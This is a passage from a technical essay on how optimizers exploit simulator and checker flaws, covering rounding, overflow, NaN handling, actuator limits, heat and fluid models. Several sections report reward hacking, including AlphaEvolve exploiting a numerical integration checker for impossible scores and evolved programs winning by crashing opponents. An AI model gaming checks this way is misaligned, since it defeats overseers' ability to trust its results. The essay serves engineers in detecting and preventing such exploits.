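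The impact adds 8 per cent to the rod's energy when it should have reduced it. The upward impulse spins the rod and drives its tip backwards, so friction pushes the rod forwards. Newton's restitution law then sets the tip's speed regardless of how much energy that takes. For this rod at this angle, the gain disappears when *e* is 0.8 or less. Defining restitution by the share of energy returned, instead of the ratio of speeds, prevents any energy gain. An engineer who keeps Newton's law can set *e* to zero for a walking robot, but this also removes any real bounce.

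**Simultaneous impacts** have no unique outcome in rigid-body mechanics. Suppose a ball moving at 1 m/s hits the first of two stationary, touching balls, all three are identical, and no energy is lost. If the simulator handles the collisions in order, the last ball leaves at 1 m/s and the others stop. If it applies Newton's law of restitution to both contacts at once, the first ball rebounds at ⅓ m/s and the other two leave together at ⅔ m/s. Both outcomes conserve momentum and energy, so conservation checks can't distinguish between them.

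The choice depends on the solver, and sometimes on the order in which it lists the contacts. An optimizer rewarded for the last ball's speed would gain 50 per cent from the sequential version. Real balls deform slightly, and the outcome depends on how the compression travels through them, which a rigid model leaves out. *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024) tests a rigid impact model on a real robot making contacts that are meant to be simultaneous. Vibration and small differences in timing make the motion just after impact vary unpredictably between repetitions, so a planned behaviour that needs one exact outcome is unlikely to work reliably on hardware.

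### Tests against real impacts

Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models*, fitted six common models to measured impacts. They found limits to how well any rigid-body model could do on the task, and the fitted parameters were hard to interpret physically. The best-fitting friction coefficient may compensate for some other error, and so can fail when the motion changes.

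Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, tested three engines, Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet. They fitted each engine's contact settings to recordings of a cube tossed onto a table and of Cassie, a two-legged robot, landing from a jump. The engines reproduced the cube's inelastic impacts surprisingly well, but generally not its bounce. For Cassie, they captured the overall motion, and the remaining error came from differences between the real robot and its model.

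These results give some reason to trust the simulation when a robot lands and stays down, but much less when it gains its speed by bouncing. They don't support trusting it for much faster impacts or impacts on a sharp corner.

Several projects extend this kind of testing. *GAUGE* (2026) compares measured real motion with the output of physics engines and of neural networks that generate video. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) replays a real robot's recorded commands in MuJoCo-based and PhysX simulations and compares how the objects respond. It leaves the objects free throughout. The shortcut of attaching them to the gripper would hide contact errors. *Physically Accurate Rigid-Body Dynamics in Particle-Based Simulation* (2026) uses problems with exact solutions, such as a block on a slope, because a robot's success or failure depends on many things besides solver error.

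Zhou and colleagues compared the simulator with hardware more directly. After the collision code was repaired, the simulator's ranking of five robot controllers agreed with their ranking on a real robot. Five controllers is a small sample, though, and a simulator can rank controllers correctly even if it gets some impacts wrong. An engineer who sees a suspicious jump or bounce can get stronger evidence by dropping the real part so that it hits at the same speed and angle, then measuring how fast it rebounds.

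## Rounding, overflow and large coordinates

The formulas for integrators and contacts assume exact numbers, but a computer rounds the result of almost every operation. The errors are usually too small to matter near the origin of the simulated world. They grow when a coordinate is large, when the same error repeats at every update, or when a number gets too big for its format.

### Fixed digits and growing gaps

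A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two, with a fixed number of digits multiplied by a power of two. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits and double precision keeps 53. Because the digits are limited, the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles whenever the numbers double. In single precision, the gap is about 0.0000001 for numbers between 1 and 2, but 1/128 for numbers between 65,536 and 131,072.

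A body 100 km from the origin, with its position stored in metres, can therefore only be at multiples of 7.8 mm. If it moves at 0.5 m/s with a time step *h* of 0.001 s, each update should move it 0.5 mm, but the new position rounds back to the old one. The body never moves, although its stored velocity is still 0.5 m/s.

Rounding can also make a body move too fast. At 5 m/s it should move 5 mm per update, but this rounds up to 7.8 mm, so it travels at 7.8 m/s. A runner gains most just above 3.9 m/s, where rounding doubles its speed. On level ground, an energy check misses this extra speed because it computes kinetic energy from the stored velocity. Halving the timestep stops the 5 m/s runner, since 2.5 mm rounds to zero. An engineer could easily blame the time stepping, so it's worth trying higher precision before settling on a cause.

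| Distance from origin | Gap in single precision | Slowest speed that moves a body, *h* = 0.001 s | Gap in double precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.0001 mm | 0.06 mm/s | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ m |
| 1 km | 0.06 mm | 3 cm/s | 1 × 10⁻¹³ m |
| 10 km | 1 mm | 0.5 m/s | 2 × 10⁻¹² m |
| 100 km | 7.8 mm | 3.9 m/s | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ m |
| 1,000 km | 6 cm | 31 m/s | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ m |

A robot can have large coordinates without travelling far, because some engines train thousands of copies side by side in one world. In a 64 by 64 grid that starts at the origin, with 5 metres between copies, the gap between adjacent representable coordinates is about 256 times larger at the far corner than one metre from the origin. This difference in rounding makes the physics slightly different for identical robots.

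### When rounding becomes drift

Computers normally round to the nearest number they can store, and break ties by choosing the one whose last binary digit is 0. They can also round up, down or towards zero. The choice matters over a long run. Suppose a body hovers about 100 metres from the origin for a million updates, and the discarded fractions vary at random. With rounding to nearest, the errors mostly cancel and leave the body about 2 mm off. With rounding towards zero, the errors all have the same direction, so they add up and move the body almost 4 metres towards the origin.

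Rounding to nearest also causes drift when the simulator repeats the same addition, as in the common example of a single-precision clock that adds 0.001 s at every update. Between 512 and 1,024 seconds, the gap between adjacent representable values is about 0.000061 s, so each addition rounds to 16 gaps, or 0.000977 s. The clock runs 2.3 per cent slow, and a score that divides distance by clock time is 2.4 per cent too high. Once the clock reaches 16,384 s, each addition rounds up to a whole gap of 0.00195 s, and the clock runs at almost twice the correct speed. It stops at 32,768 s, after about seven hours of simulated time, because 0.001 s is then less than half a gap. Counting updates with an integer and multiplying by *h* avoids the problem with almost no extra computation.

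### Overflow and Feldt's aircraft

The largest single-precision number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Under the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic, anything larger becomes infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity, or dividing zero by zero, gives NaN ("not a number"). Integers have no infinity or NaN, and in many languages a 32-bit integer that passes 2,147,483,647 wraps round to a large negative number.

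Robert Feldt's braking experiment is the best-known case of an optimizer exploiting overflow. Feldt used evolution to write many versions of one control program that would fail in different ways, so that they could outvote each other's mistakes. In the task described in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998), an aircraft landing on a runway hooks a cable attached to two drums of tape, and the program sets the brake pressure on the drums. Lehman and colleagues describe the system as being on an aircraft carrier. Every 10 metres, the program used the length of cable let out and the speed of the drum to choose a new pressure.

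The aircraft weighed 4 to 25 tonnes and arrived at 30 to 100 m/s. Each had to stop within 335 metres without exceeding 360 kN in the cable, 2.8 g on the pilot, or the hook force that the airframe could take. The score was the sum of the penalties for breaking these four limits, so a perfect program scored zero. Three of the penalties were for too much force.

Feldt expected evolution to need many generations, but according to Lehman and colleagues, it produced nearly perfect programs almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. Nobody could find a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so suspicion fell on the simulator. When the hook caught the cable, the programs created a force so large that its value overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. Zero force puts no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, so the programs received perfect scores for extremely violent braking.

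The exact mechanism isn't clear. Floating-point overflow normally gives infinity, so the zero may have come from a later step, such as dividing by an infinite quantity or converting the result to an integer. Zero force throughout the landing would have let the aircraft run off the end of the runway, which the 1998 scoring penalized, so perhaps the zero affected only the recorded stress, or only part of the braking.

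A check for forces that are too *small* would have caught it. An aircraft with the maximum permitted energy, 88.1 million joules, needs an average braking force of at least 263 kN to stop in 335 metres, so a simulated stop within that distance with a lower peak force must be an error.

The programs Feldt published look much more like solutions to a hard problem. He ran evolution 80 times, with 1,000 programs and 200 generations in each run, and tested the best program from each run on 10,000 landings. The best of these 80 failed 392 landings, and the average was about 1,300 failures. Feldt warned that the evaluation environment was a single point of failure. Voting can't remove an exploit if all the programs evolved in the same faulty simulator.

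Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, then used 400 evolved programs to map which landings were difficult. Light, fast aircraft tended to exceed the limit on the pilot. No program exceeded the cable limit, so he suggested that a weaker, cheaper cable might be enough. Given the earlier overflow, an engineer should check that the simulator can report an exceeded limit, for example by applying full brakes to the heaviest aircraft.

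The abstract of Feldt's thesis, reproduced in Langdon's *Genetic Programming entries for Robert Feldt*, compares a search that exploits the behaviour of software to an organism exploiting a niche. Lehman and colleagues say researchers later recognized this work as an important early contribution to search-based software engineering. In search-based testing, the tester deliberately rewards failure. To look for overflow in a simulator, for instance, the tester can score each input by the largest number in the calculation.

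### Invalid numbers that pass a check

Any less-than, greater-than or equality comparison with a NaN is false. A safety check that ends an episode if the force is greater than a limit therefore lets the episode continue when the force is NaN. If the check instead lets the episode continue only when the force is at or below the limit, a NaN force ends the episode.

Lehman and colleagues describe a similar loophole that did not involve NaN. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, had to fix a sorting program and made it return an empty list, which passed because no numbers were out of order.

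A reward function can turn a NaN into the maximum reward. Suppose the code keeps the reward between 0 and 1 by first applying the C function *fmin* to cap it at 1, then *fmax* to stop it falling below 0. If one input is NaN, both functions return the other, so *fmin* turns a NaN into 1. Code that ranks candidates can also favor NaNs. NumPy, a widely used Python library, sorts them to the end of a list, after the largest number, so code that takes the last ten entries as the best candidates will pick the NaNs first.

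A simulation can produce a NaN without any extreme motion. If the code divides a body's velocity by its speed to find its direction, it computes 0/0 whenever the body stands still.

Invalid runs should get the worst possible score. Otherwise, if an agent loses reward at every step and a NaN ends the episode, it can avoid further losses by crashing the simulator. In a 1997 tournament at the University of Texas at Austin, where programs played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, one program won by making its opponents crash. The program was an evolved neural network that could output very large coordinates, and Lehman and colleagues report that it learned to open with a move extremely far away. The other programs enlarged their boards to include the move, ran out of memory and forfeited.

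### Geometric tests that flip

Collision code repeatedly works out which side of a surface a point is on. In two dimensions, for a wall from *A* to *B* and a point *P*, the answer is the sign of

(*Bx* − *Ax*)(*Py* − *Ay*) − (*By* − *Ay*)(*Px* − *Ax*)

Near the wall, this value is close to zero, so rounding can change its sign. The order of operations also matters. Multiplying out the brackets gives an algebraically equivalent formula, but for points 100 km east and 100 km north of the origin, its products are about 10¹⁰, and single-precision numbers of that size are 1,024 apart. If the points are a metre apart, the true answer is about 1, so the computed sign is meaningless.

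A wrong sign does the most damage when it contradicts another test. For example, many simulated floors are made of triangles. If rounding puts a foot just outside both triangles at a shared edge, the engine finds no contact and the foot drops through the seam. Speedrunners look for similar gaps in video games. A creature that can place its foot accurately enough may be able to fall through every time. Thresholds meant to protect geometric code can also cause problems, as the one in PhysX did when cans flew out of baskets.

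### Graphics processors and the order of addition

Graphics processors save time and memory by using fewer digits. Half precision keeps 11 binary digits, so positions near 100 metres are stored in steps of about 6 cm. The largest number it can hold is 65,504, so Feldt's 263 kN would overflow if stored in newtons. Some processors also round the inputs of single-precision matrix multiplications to 11 binary digits when a library setting allows it. An engineer who has asked for single precision needs to check that every stage uses it.

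Rounding also makes the order of addition matter. In single precision, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the first step rounds away the 1. Doing the subtraction before adding the 1 gives 1. A graphics processor may add contact forces in whatever order its parallel calculations finish, so two runs from the same state can differ, and chaotic motion can amplify the difference.

This makes an exploit harder to replay and favours lucky candidates when the search keeps the best score from many noisy runs. Running the winners several more times removes much of that luck. Some software offers a deterministic mode that fixes the order, though it usually runs more slowly.

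### Program search against numerical checkers

Programs that write programs have recently exploited numerical errors in mathematics too. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a large language model to rewrite programs and an automatic checker to score them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reports a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions. The checker has the same role as a physics simulator and also computes with limited accuracy.

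AlphaEvolve's first problem was to propose a function that overlaps strongly with shifted copies of itself, relative to the square of its total size. A proof shows that this ratio cannot exceed 0.411. The checker estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and got impossibly high scores. Numerical integration evaluates a function at a limited number of points, so it can go wrong in the same way as the plan for the bead on the wire.

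Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried this problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed size. A finite sum gives the exact integral of such a function, apart from rounding, so an optimizer would have nothing to exploit between the points. Another exploitable error arose when the checker tested only separate points for conditions that should hold everywhere, such as a function being positive.

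Exact arithmetic made a difference in a problem that depended on where a function last changes sign. Some candidates had double roots, where the curve touches zero without crossing it, and a tiny rounding error can create or hide a crossing. Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast floating-point checker, which they call leaky, with a slower but more reliable one that used rational arithmetic, which stores each number as a fraction of two integers and never rounds. For a related bound on sphere packing, they had to build the checker with extended precision and rational arithmetic. But exact arithmetic alone wouldn't have stopped the integration exploit, which depended on the choice of points, not on rounding.

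Many checkers also accept answers within some tolerance, and how much passing proves depends on the problem. AlphaEvolve arranged 593 spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions with a total overlap below about 10⁻²⁰, which was small enough to prove that an exact arrangement exists. In another problem, the checker accepted sets of points on a sphere with an error below 10⁻⁸, which Georgiev and colleagues call only high-precision candidates. They suggest certifying these candidates with Arb, a library that computes guaranteed error bounds along with each number, but leave this to future work.

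Their checker for a stack of blocks leaning over the edge of a table shows how easily an invalid value can get through. For a single block, it rejects a position that is too far out and otherwise returns the position as the score. Any comparison with NaN is false, so the checker would not reject a NaN and would return it as the score. With two or more blocks, a later check would reject the NaN because it accepts only values inside a range. AlphaEvolve found the correct solution rather than exploiting this gap, and left a safety margin of exactly twice the checker's tolerance.

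*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes an AlphaEvolve checker that rejects malformed outputs and may subtract a small penalty for numerical instability. A penalty works only if it exceeds the most that instability can add to the score. If the engineer can't bound that gain, rejecting the unstable candidate is safer.

### Repairs and their costs

| Repair | What it fixes | Cost or remaining problem |
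|---|---|---|
| Double precision | Large coordinates and most slow drift | Twice the memory; much slower on many consumer graphics processors |
| Local coordinates | Large coordinates | Extra code, and possible errors when the origin moves |
| Compensated summation | Small additions lost from a running total | Several operations instead of one, and an extra stored number |
| Range and NaN checks | Overflow and invalid values | Very cheap, but they miss wrong values that look plausible |
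| Exact predicates | Geometric tests with the wrong sign | Slower near ties, and only as accurate as the stored positions |

Double precision is usually the simplest fix on an ordinary processor, but many consumer graphics processors do double-precision arithmetic at only 1/32 or 1/64 of their single-precision speed. Local coordinates avoid this slowdown by measuring positions from a nearby point. Within 100 metres of that point, the gap between neighbouring single-precision values is less than 0.01 mm, wherever the point is. Bodies that touch must use the same local origin, so the engineer should test contacts between bodies that started with different ones.

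Compensated summation stores the part of each addition that rounding discarded and adds it back at the next update. For the body at 100 km, the discarded movement builds up until the eighth update, when it exceeds half a gap and the body jumps 7.8 mm. Later jumps come about every 16 updates, which gives the correct average speed of 0.5 m/s. The collision code must still handle a body that stands still and then jumps, so compensated summation works better for clocks and running totals than for positions.

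An exact predicate first computes a geometric test in ordinary arithmetic, along with a limit on the rounding error. If the result is further from zero than that limit, its sign must be correct. Otherwise the program repeats the calculation exactly. Most tests need only the first calculation, but an optimizer that keeps a simulated foot on an edge can force the slower, exact one at every update.

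Compiler settings can undo some of these repairs. "Fast math" options let the compiler rearrange sums as if arithmetic were exact, which can delete the correction in compensated summation. They may also let it assume that NaNs never occur and remove the check for them. The engineer should test the finished program by feeding it a NaN and confirming that the NaN gets the worst score. Another easy test is to move the whole scene 100 km and rerun it, because a flat world with uniform gravity should give the same scores in both places.

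## Actuators that supply energy without limit, cost or wear

A simulator can be free of every error described so far and still let its motors supply unlimited energy. The equations of motion take each motor's force as an input, but they don't include the battery that powers the motor, the heat it produces or the damage to its gears. Unless somebody adds these to the model, the simulated motor never runs out of energy, overheats or wears out, and an optimizer can find movements that no real motor could make or survive.

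### One motor with and without a speed limit

Many simulated joints have only one limit, a cap on torque (turning force). A real electric motor also loses torque as it speeds up, because a spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the supply. In the simplest model, torque falls in a straight line from the stall torque *M*₀, at a standstill, to zero at the no-load speed *s*₀. Power is torque times speed, so at speed *s*:

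power = *M*₀ × *s* × (1 − *s*/*s*₀)

This is largest at half the no-load speed, where it equals *M*₀*s*₀/4.

Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, fitted a limit of this kind to the knees of Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. The fitted knee can deliver 97 N·m at speeds up to 9.48 rad/s. Above that, its torque falls in a straight line to zero at 25.03 rad/s. Extending this line back to a standstill gives an *M*₀ of 156.1 N·m, so the most power the knee can deliver is 156.1 × 25.03 / 4, or about 977 watts. Here is the same knee with and without the sloping part of the limit:

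| Knee speed | Power with only a 97 N·m cap | Power with the fitted limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 rad/s | 485 W | 485 W |
| 12.5 rad/s | 1,213 W | 977 W |
| 20 rad/s | 1,940 W | 628 W |
| 25 rad/s | 2,425 W | 5 W |
| 40 rad/s | 3,880 W | 0 |

At 20 rad/s, the end of a 30 cm shin moves at 6 m/s relative to the knee, which is plausible for a fast run. At this speed, the joint with only a torque cap has three times the power of the fitted one. Over one radian, it does 97 joules of work instead of 31. The extra 66 joules would lift a 30 kg robot by 22 cm, and each leg could gain this extra energy at every stride. The real gap may be larger, because the available torque at Spot's knee also depends on the knee's angle.

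No consistency check inside the simulator will find those 66 joules, because all such checks use equations that omit the motor's limit. Even an energy check would pass, since the motor did 97 joules of work and the robot received 97 joules. The engineer needs outside information, such as a data sheet or a motor test. The engineer can then easily log torque times speed for each joint in a winning run and compare the peak with what the real motor can deliver.

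### A battery that all the joints share

Even if each of a robot's motors stays within its own limit, together they may need more power than the battery can supply. Jumping is the obvious case, because the legs and arms all push at once. A battery's voltage drops under a heavy load, and if it drops too far, the robot's electronics shut down.

Ongan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids*, ran into this when they trained a humanoid to jump up to a set of monkey bars, swing along them and jump down. In their battery model, the voltage moves towards

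51 − 0.0375 × (sum of all joint torques in N·m)

with a time constant of 0.1 seconds and a floor of 30 volts. The simulator then scales every motor's stall torque and no-load speed by the current voltage divided by 51. On the real robot, the joints' combined mechanical power peaked at 2.11 kilowatts during the jump, and the voltage fell as low as 34.7 volts. By the model's rule, that leaves each motor with 68 per cent of its torque and 68 per cent of its speed. Its maximum power is therefore down to 46 per cent, just when the robot needs it most.

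Before Ongan and colleagues added the model, the jump drew enough current to shut the robot down. With the model and a penalty for letting the voltage fall below 40 volts, this never happened in hardware trials, and the robot completed the whole sequence in 14 of 15 attempts. They don't separate the effect of the model from that of the penalty.

Their formula also leaves out speed. Because it depends on torque, a fast movement with little torque hardly lowers the simulated voltage, even though it can use a lot of power. This probably did no harm in their task, since they tuned the model to recordings of real jumps, but an optimizer might exploit it in a sprinting task.

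### Heat

A motor holding a load in place does no mechanical work, so an energy tally based on mechanical work counts nothing for it. But producing the torque requires current, which heats the windings in proportion to the torque squared. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) measured this on the Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot, in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*. By their figures, a hip or thigh motor turns about 49 watts into heat when holding 10 N·m and nearly 200 watts when holding 20 N·m. A simulator that doesn't model motor heating therefore lets a robot crouch, lean or hang from one arm indefinitely.

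The baseline controller, trained without a model of heat, made the robot crouch. With a 5 kg load at 1 m/s, the robot ran for 19 minutes before a motor overheated and it shut down. With a controller trained on a thermal model, the robot walked upright on straighter legs and lasted 174 minutes, until the battery was empty. It drew 142 watts, compared with 244 for the baseline. Each controller had only one run in this test, though the baseline had the advantage of a cooler room. On a factory circuit with stairs and no load, the robot lasted 111 minutes with the baseline and 193 with the controller trained on the thermal model.

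Adding temperature to the simulated state would not have been enough, because a training episode lasts seconds and a motor takes tens of minutes to heat up. An extra 10 watts of heat raises a motor's temperature by only half a degree in 20 seconds, too little to affect what the algorithm learns, but eventually raises it by about 20 degrees if the robot keeps walking the same way. Ségas and colleagues therefore penalized the temperature each motor would finally reach. They calculated it from the average squared torque and joint speed over about a second, using a model of how heat flows between the twelve motors, the body and the air.

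In that model, air cools the motors better when the robot moves faster. The penalty used the commanded speed rather than the actual speed "to prevent reward hacking". Otherwise the policy could presumably have lowered its simulated motor temperatures by running faster than commanded.

Ongan and colleagues needed a much faster heat model, because an arm motor near its torque limit can overheat within a few swings. Their model represents each motor's winding temperature as a number between 0 and 1. At full load, this number rises from 0 to 1 in about 1.1 seconds, and when the load stops it decays with a time constant of 5 seconds. Any load above a fifth of the stall torque eventually brings it to 1.

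### Latency and learned actuator models

Latency can make a joint that settles in simulation swing wildly on the robot. The simplest way to model it is with a queue that holds every command for a fixed time. Miller and colleagues timed messages to Spot's motors and chose a delay of 5 milliseconds. A knee moving at 20 rad/s turns nearly 6 degrees in that time.

Some actuators have delays that a fixed queue can't represent. ANYmal, for example, has a spring in each joint, and the joint's response time changes with the size of the movement. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict each joint's torque from its recent position errors and speeds. They needed less than four minutes of recordings because all twelve joints supplied data at once.

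They compared three actuator models by training a walking controller with each one and running it on the robot. One was an ideal motor that delivers any commanded torque instantly. Another was a hand-built model with several delays, which they had tuned for more than a week. With a controller trained on either of these, the robot's legs shook violently and it fell before completing a step, probably because the models got the delays wrong. With the controller trained on the third model, the network, the robot walked, and a version trained for speed reached 1.5 m/s, 25 per cent faster than ANYmal's previous record.

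On recordings set aside for testing, the network's average torque error was 0.74 N·m, compared with 3.55 for the ideal motor. On movements made by the trained controllers, which differed from those in the training recordings, the network's error rose to 0.97 N·m, still far below the ideal motor's 5.74. But a learned actuator model is itself a simulator of one joint, and an optimizer can push it into movements its training data doesn't cover. Hwangbo and colleagues saw an early sign of this when the recordings covered too narrow a range of frequencies and the simulated robot developed unnatural oscillations during training.

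### Gears, structure and wear

**Gear friction** takes some energy out of every movement. Without it, a simulated robot can jiggle a joint without losing energy to friction, which may help it slide or keep its balance. Engineers usually model friction as a torque that opposes the motion. Miller and colleagues fitted 0.18 N·m for Spot's knees, which drive a screw, and only 0.008 N·m for its hips. At 20 rad/s, the knee loses 3.6 watts to friction, far less than the 1,300 watts it would gain from the missing speed limit.

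**Backlash** is the small gap between gear teeth. When a real motor reverses, it turns through this gap without moving the joint until the teeth hit each other. Half a degree of backlash at the knee lets the end of a 30 cm shin move 2.6 mm with no motor force on it. A simulator without backlash favours controllers that reverse their motors constantly or rely on very precise foot placement. The usual model gives the motor and the joint separate angles and transmits no torque while the difference between them is inside the gap. This adds a light, fast-moving part and a new kind of collision, so the simulation may need a shorter timestep.

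**Structural loads** never break a rigid simulated body. The simulator already computes the forces at joints and contacts, so an engineer can compare them with each part's rated strength and end the trial when a force exceeds that rating. Ongan and colleagues were worried about the cables in their humanoid's limbs, so they added up the torques in each limb and penalized any total above a set limit.

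Wear builds up over weeks or months, so it never appears in a short trial. A controller that makes 50 decisions a second and reverses a motor at every one will reverse it 180,000 times an hour. A gait with two strides a second might need only 14,400 reversals an hour. Engineers rarely know how many reversals a gearbox will survive, so they tend to penalize sudden changes of command instead of modelling the damage.

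### Why free actions lead to bang-bang control

Optimizers often choose commands at one extreme or the other, which engineers call bang-bang control. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain it with a result from the 1950s and 1960s. Suppose an agent chooses a motor command *a* between −1 and 1, and its effect on the motion is proportional to *a*. Let *k* be the future reward that the agent gains at that moment per unit of command. The best choice depends on what the command costs:

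- With no cost, the agent maximizes *ka*. If *k* is positive, the best command is 1, and if *k* is negative, it is −1.
- With a cost of |*a*|, the best command is full power when *k* is above 1 or below −1, and zero otherwise.
- With a cost of *a*², the best command is *k*/2, up to the limits.

Only the third case rewards moderate commands. Its cost also has the same form as heating, which grows with the square of torque.

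Seyde and colleagues restricted four reinforcement-learning algorithms to the two extreme commands for each joint. On most tasks from Tassa and colleagues' benchmark suite, the restricted agents scored about as well as agents that could also choose any command in between. The unrestricted agents had mostly come to use the extremes too, especially on walking and running tasks. The restricted agents did worse when the task penalized large commands. In one such task, they could swing a pole upright but couldn't hold it there gently.

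The restricted agents also coped equally well with simulated sensor noise, delays and lower control rates. This is weak evidence about hardware, because none of these tests included a motor that could overheat or a gear that could wear out. For some problems, bang-bang control is the fastest way to reach a goal, and a real motor may tolerate it for a few seconds. It becomes an exploit when the score depends on the simulated motor reversing faster, or for longer, than the real one can.

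Seyde and colleagues then tried two penalties, one on the size of the command and one on its change since the last decision. Both made the commands smaller and smoother, but the resulting gaits were only slightly more robust, and the four-legged agent scored lower on its original task. The penalties did more harm in tasks where reward was rare. Unrestricted agents learned to save effort by doing almost nothing, so they never found the reward and scored zero.

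### Forces without a reaction

A missing motor limit doesn't violate the laws of mechanics, but a force without an equal and opposite reaction does. Only outside forces, such as gravity and contact with the ground, should change a robot's total momentum.

Most engines also let the user apply a force directly to a body. This is convenient when the agent's legs or wheels aren't worth simulating, but the force acts only on the agent, with no opposite force on anything else. Suppose a 50 kg character can push itself sideways with 200 newtons. If it jumps and keeps pushing for half a second in the air, it gains 2 m/s, while a real jumper could not change course. If the action can also point upwards and exceeds 490 newtons, the character can fly. Box surfing in the hide-and-seek game relied on such a force.

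The same mistake can occur inside a body. A motor at the shoulder should turn the arm one way and the torso the other. If the code applies the torque only to the arm, the agent can set its whole body spinning in mid-air by swinging the arm, and can keep spinning indefinitely.

These forces also have no torque-speed limit. A constant push of 200 newtons supplies 200 watts at 1 m/s and 2,000 watts at 10 m/s, so the agent gets more power the faster it moves. Energy accounting will usually count all of this as actuator work, but a momentum check can catch the error if the engineer doesn't list the agent's push as a legitimate outside force. The fix is to apply an opposite force to whatever the agent is pushing against, and to apply no force when the agent is touching nothing.

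### Limits, modelled costs and penalties

If a simulator makes a movement unrealistically easy, an engineer can correct this in three ways. A hard limit, such as the torque-speed line, makes the movement impossible. Modelling the consequences allows the movement but applies its physical effects, such as weaker motors after the voltage drops. A reward penalty subtracts points for the movement without changing the physics.

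**Penalties** are the easiest to add, but an agent will accept one whenever the movement gains more reward than the penalty removes. Suppose a task gives one point per metre and subtracts 0.001 points per joule. The 66 joules from the knee without a speed limit lose the agent 0.066 points, but if they carry the robot 10 cm further, it gains 0.1. *Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states formally that adding an energy penalty changes which policy is best and gives up some task reward for efficiency. The paper also uses a second kind of reward, which depends only on changes in quantities such as stored energy and provably leaves the best policy the same. This can speed up learning, but if the best policy is an exploit, it will remain the best policy.

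The designer has to choose the weight of a penalty, and the thermal experiments show how sensitive the result can be to that choice. Ségas and colleagues trained controllers with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.1, the thermal penalty did no better than a simpler penalty on squared torque, which gave a predicted peak of 80 °C with a 5 kg load. At 0.2, the peak was 72 °C, but the robot followed speed commands 18 to 19 per cent less accurately on stairs. At 0.3, the peak was 67 °C, but accuracy also fell on rough ground and downhill slopes. The Go2 shuts down at about 86 °C, and the penalty does not guarantee that a policy will stay below that.

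Penalties work better for choosing among movements that the machine can make. In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) put a physical model of motor losses into the reward and report that the ANYmal robot used 32 per cent less energy per unit of weight and distance than with earlier methods.

If a simulator models the physical effects of using an actuator, such as battery sag and heating, the reward doesn't need a weighted penalty for them, because the agent loses reward only through what happens to its body. This works only if the effects appear before the episode ends. A battery sags within a tenth of a second, but a walking robot heats up too slowly.

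A policy can't trade hard limits away for reward, and enforcing them in simulation can make the real robot faster. In *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2023), Shin, Song and colleagues enforced the motors' torque-speed limits during training, and their 45 kg robot ran at 6.5 m/s. Miller and colleagues trained a first controller, recorded it on Spot, and then searched for the friction and torque-speed values that made simulated recordings best match the real ones. After they retrained with these values, Spot's top speed rose from 3.8 to 5.2 m/s. They also adjusted some reward weights slightly, so the better motor model may not account for the whole increase.

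An agent can come to rely on a hard limit, for example by always commanding more than the joint can deliver. Ongan and colleagues clipped commands that exceeded the limit and penalized the amount clipped, so that the policy would learn to stay within the limit on its own.

Inaccurate data can also make an actuator limit too strict or too loose. Miller and colleagues began their search with a guessed torque limit of 70 N·m at a standstill, falling linearly to zero at 20 rad/s. That allows at most 350 watts, about a third of what the knee can deliver in their fitted model. Even with the fitted limits, the real Spot swung its legs forward more slowly than the simulation predicted, which they attribute to limits on power distribution that they had left out.

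A good fit doesn't guarantee physically correct values either. When Ségas and colleagues fitted their thermal model to temperatures alone, the model estimated the robot's idle power at 18 watts, but the measured value was 44. Multiplying all the heat sources, heat capacities and cooling rates by the same number leaves the predicted temperatures unchanged, so they also had to measure electrical power to determine the scale.

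The straight torque-speed line is itself an approximation. According to *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026), the line overestimates the available torque at high speed, because some of the battery's voltage goes to a part of the motor current that produces no torque. An optimizer maximizing speed will push the motor into this range, so the engineer should test the motor at the speeds and torques of the highest-scoring run, even if they are far outside its normal use.

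## Approximating fluids, air and soft bodies

Even with a realistic motor, a simulated fish can swim impossibly well if the simulator models the water inaccurately. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) divides the water into small cells and calculates how it moves. *Realizing Robotic Swimming with Unified Fluid-Robot Multiphysics* (2025) simulates an eel robot this way in a pool 122 centimetres square, with cells 1 centimetre wide. A single layer of the pool has almost 15,000 cells, and the simulator must update them all at every timestep. A search with millions of trials would take far too long with CFD, so most simulators calculate the force on each body part directly from that part's motion, using a formula.

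These formulas are stateless, meaning the simulator stores nothing about the water. Most are also quasi-steady, which means they compute the force from the body's current velocity and angle as if the flow around it had already settled. They omit the wake, the moving water a body leaves behind. Many also omit added mass, the inertia of the water a body must push aside whenever it changes speed.

### Sims's water and MuJoCo's

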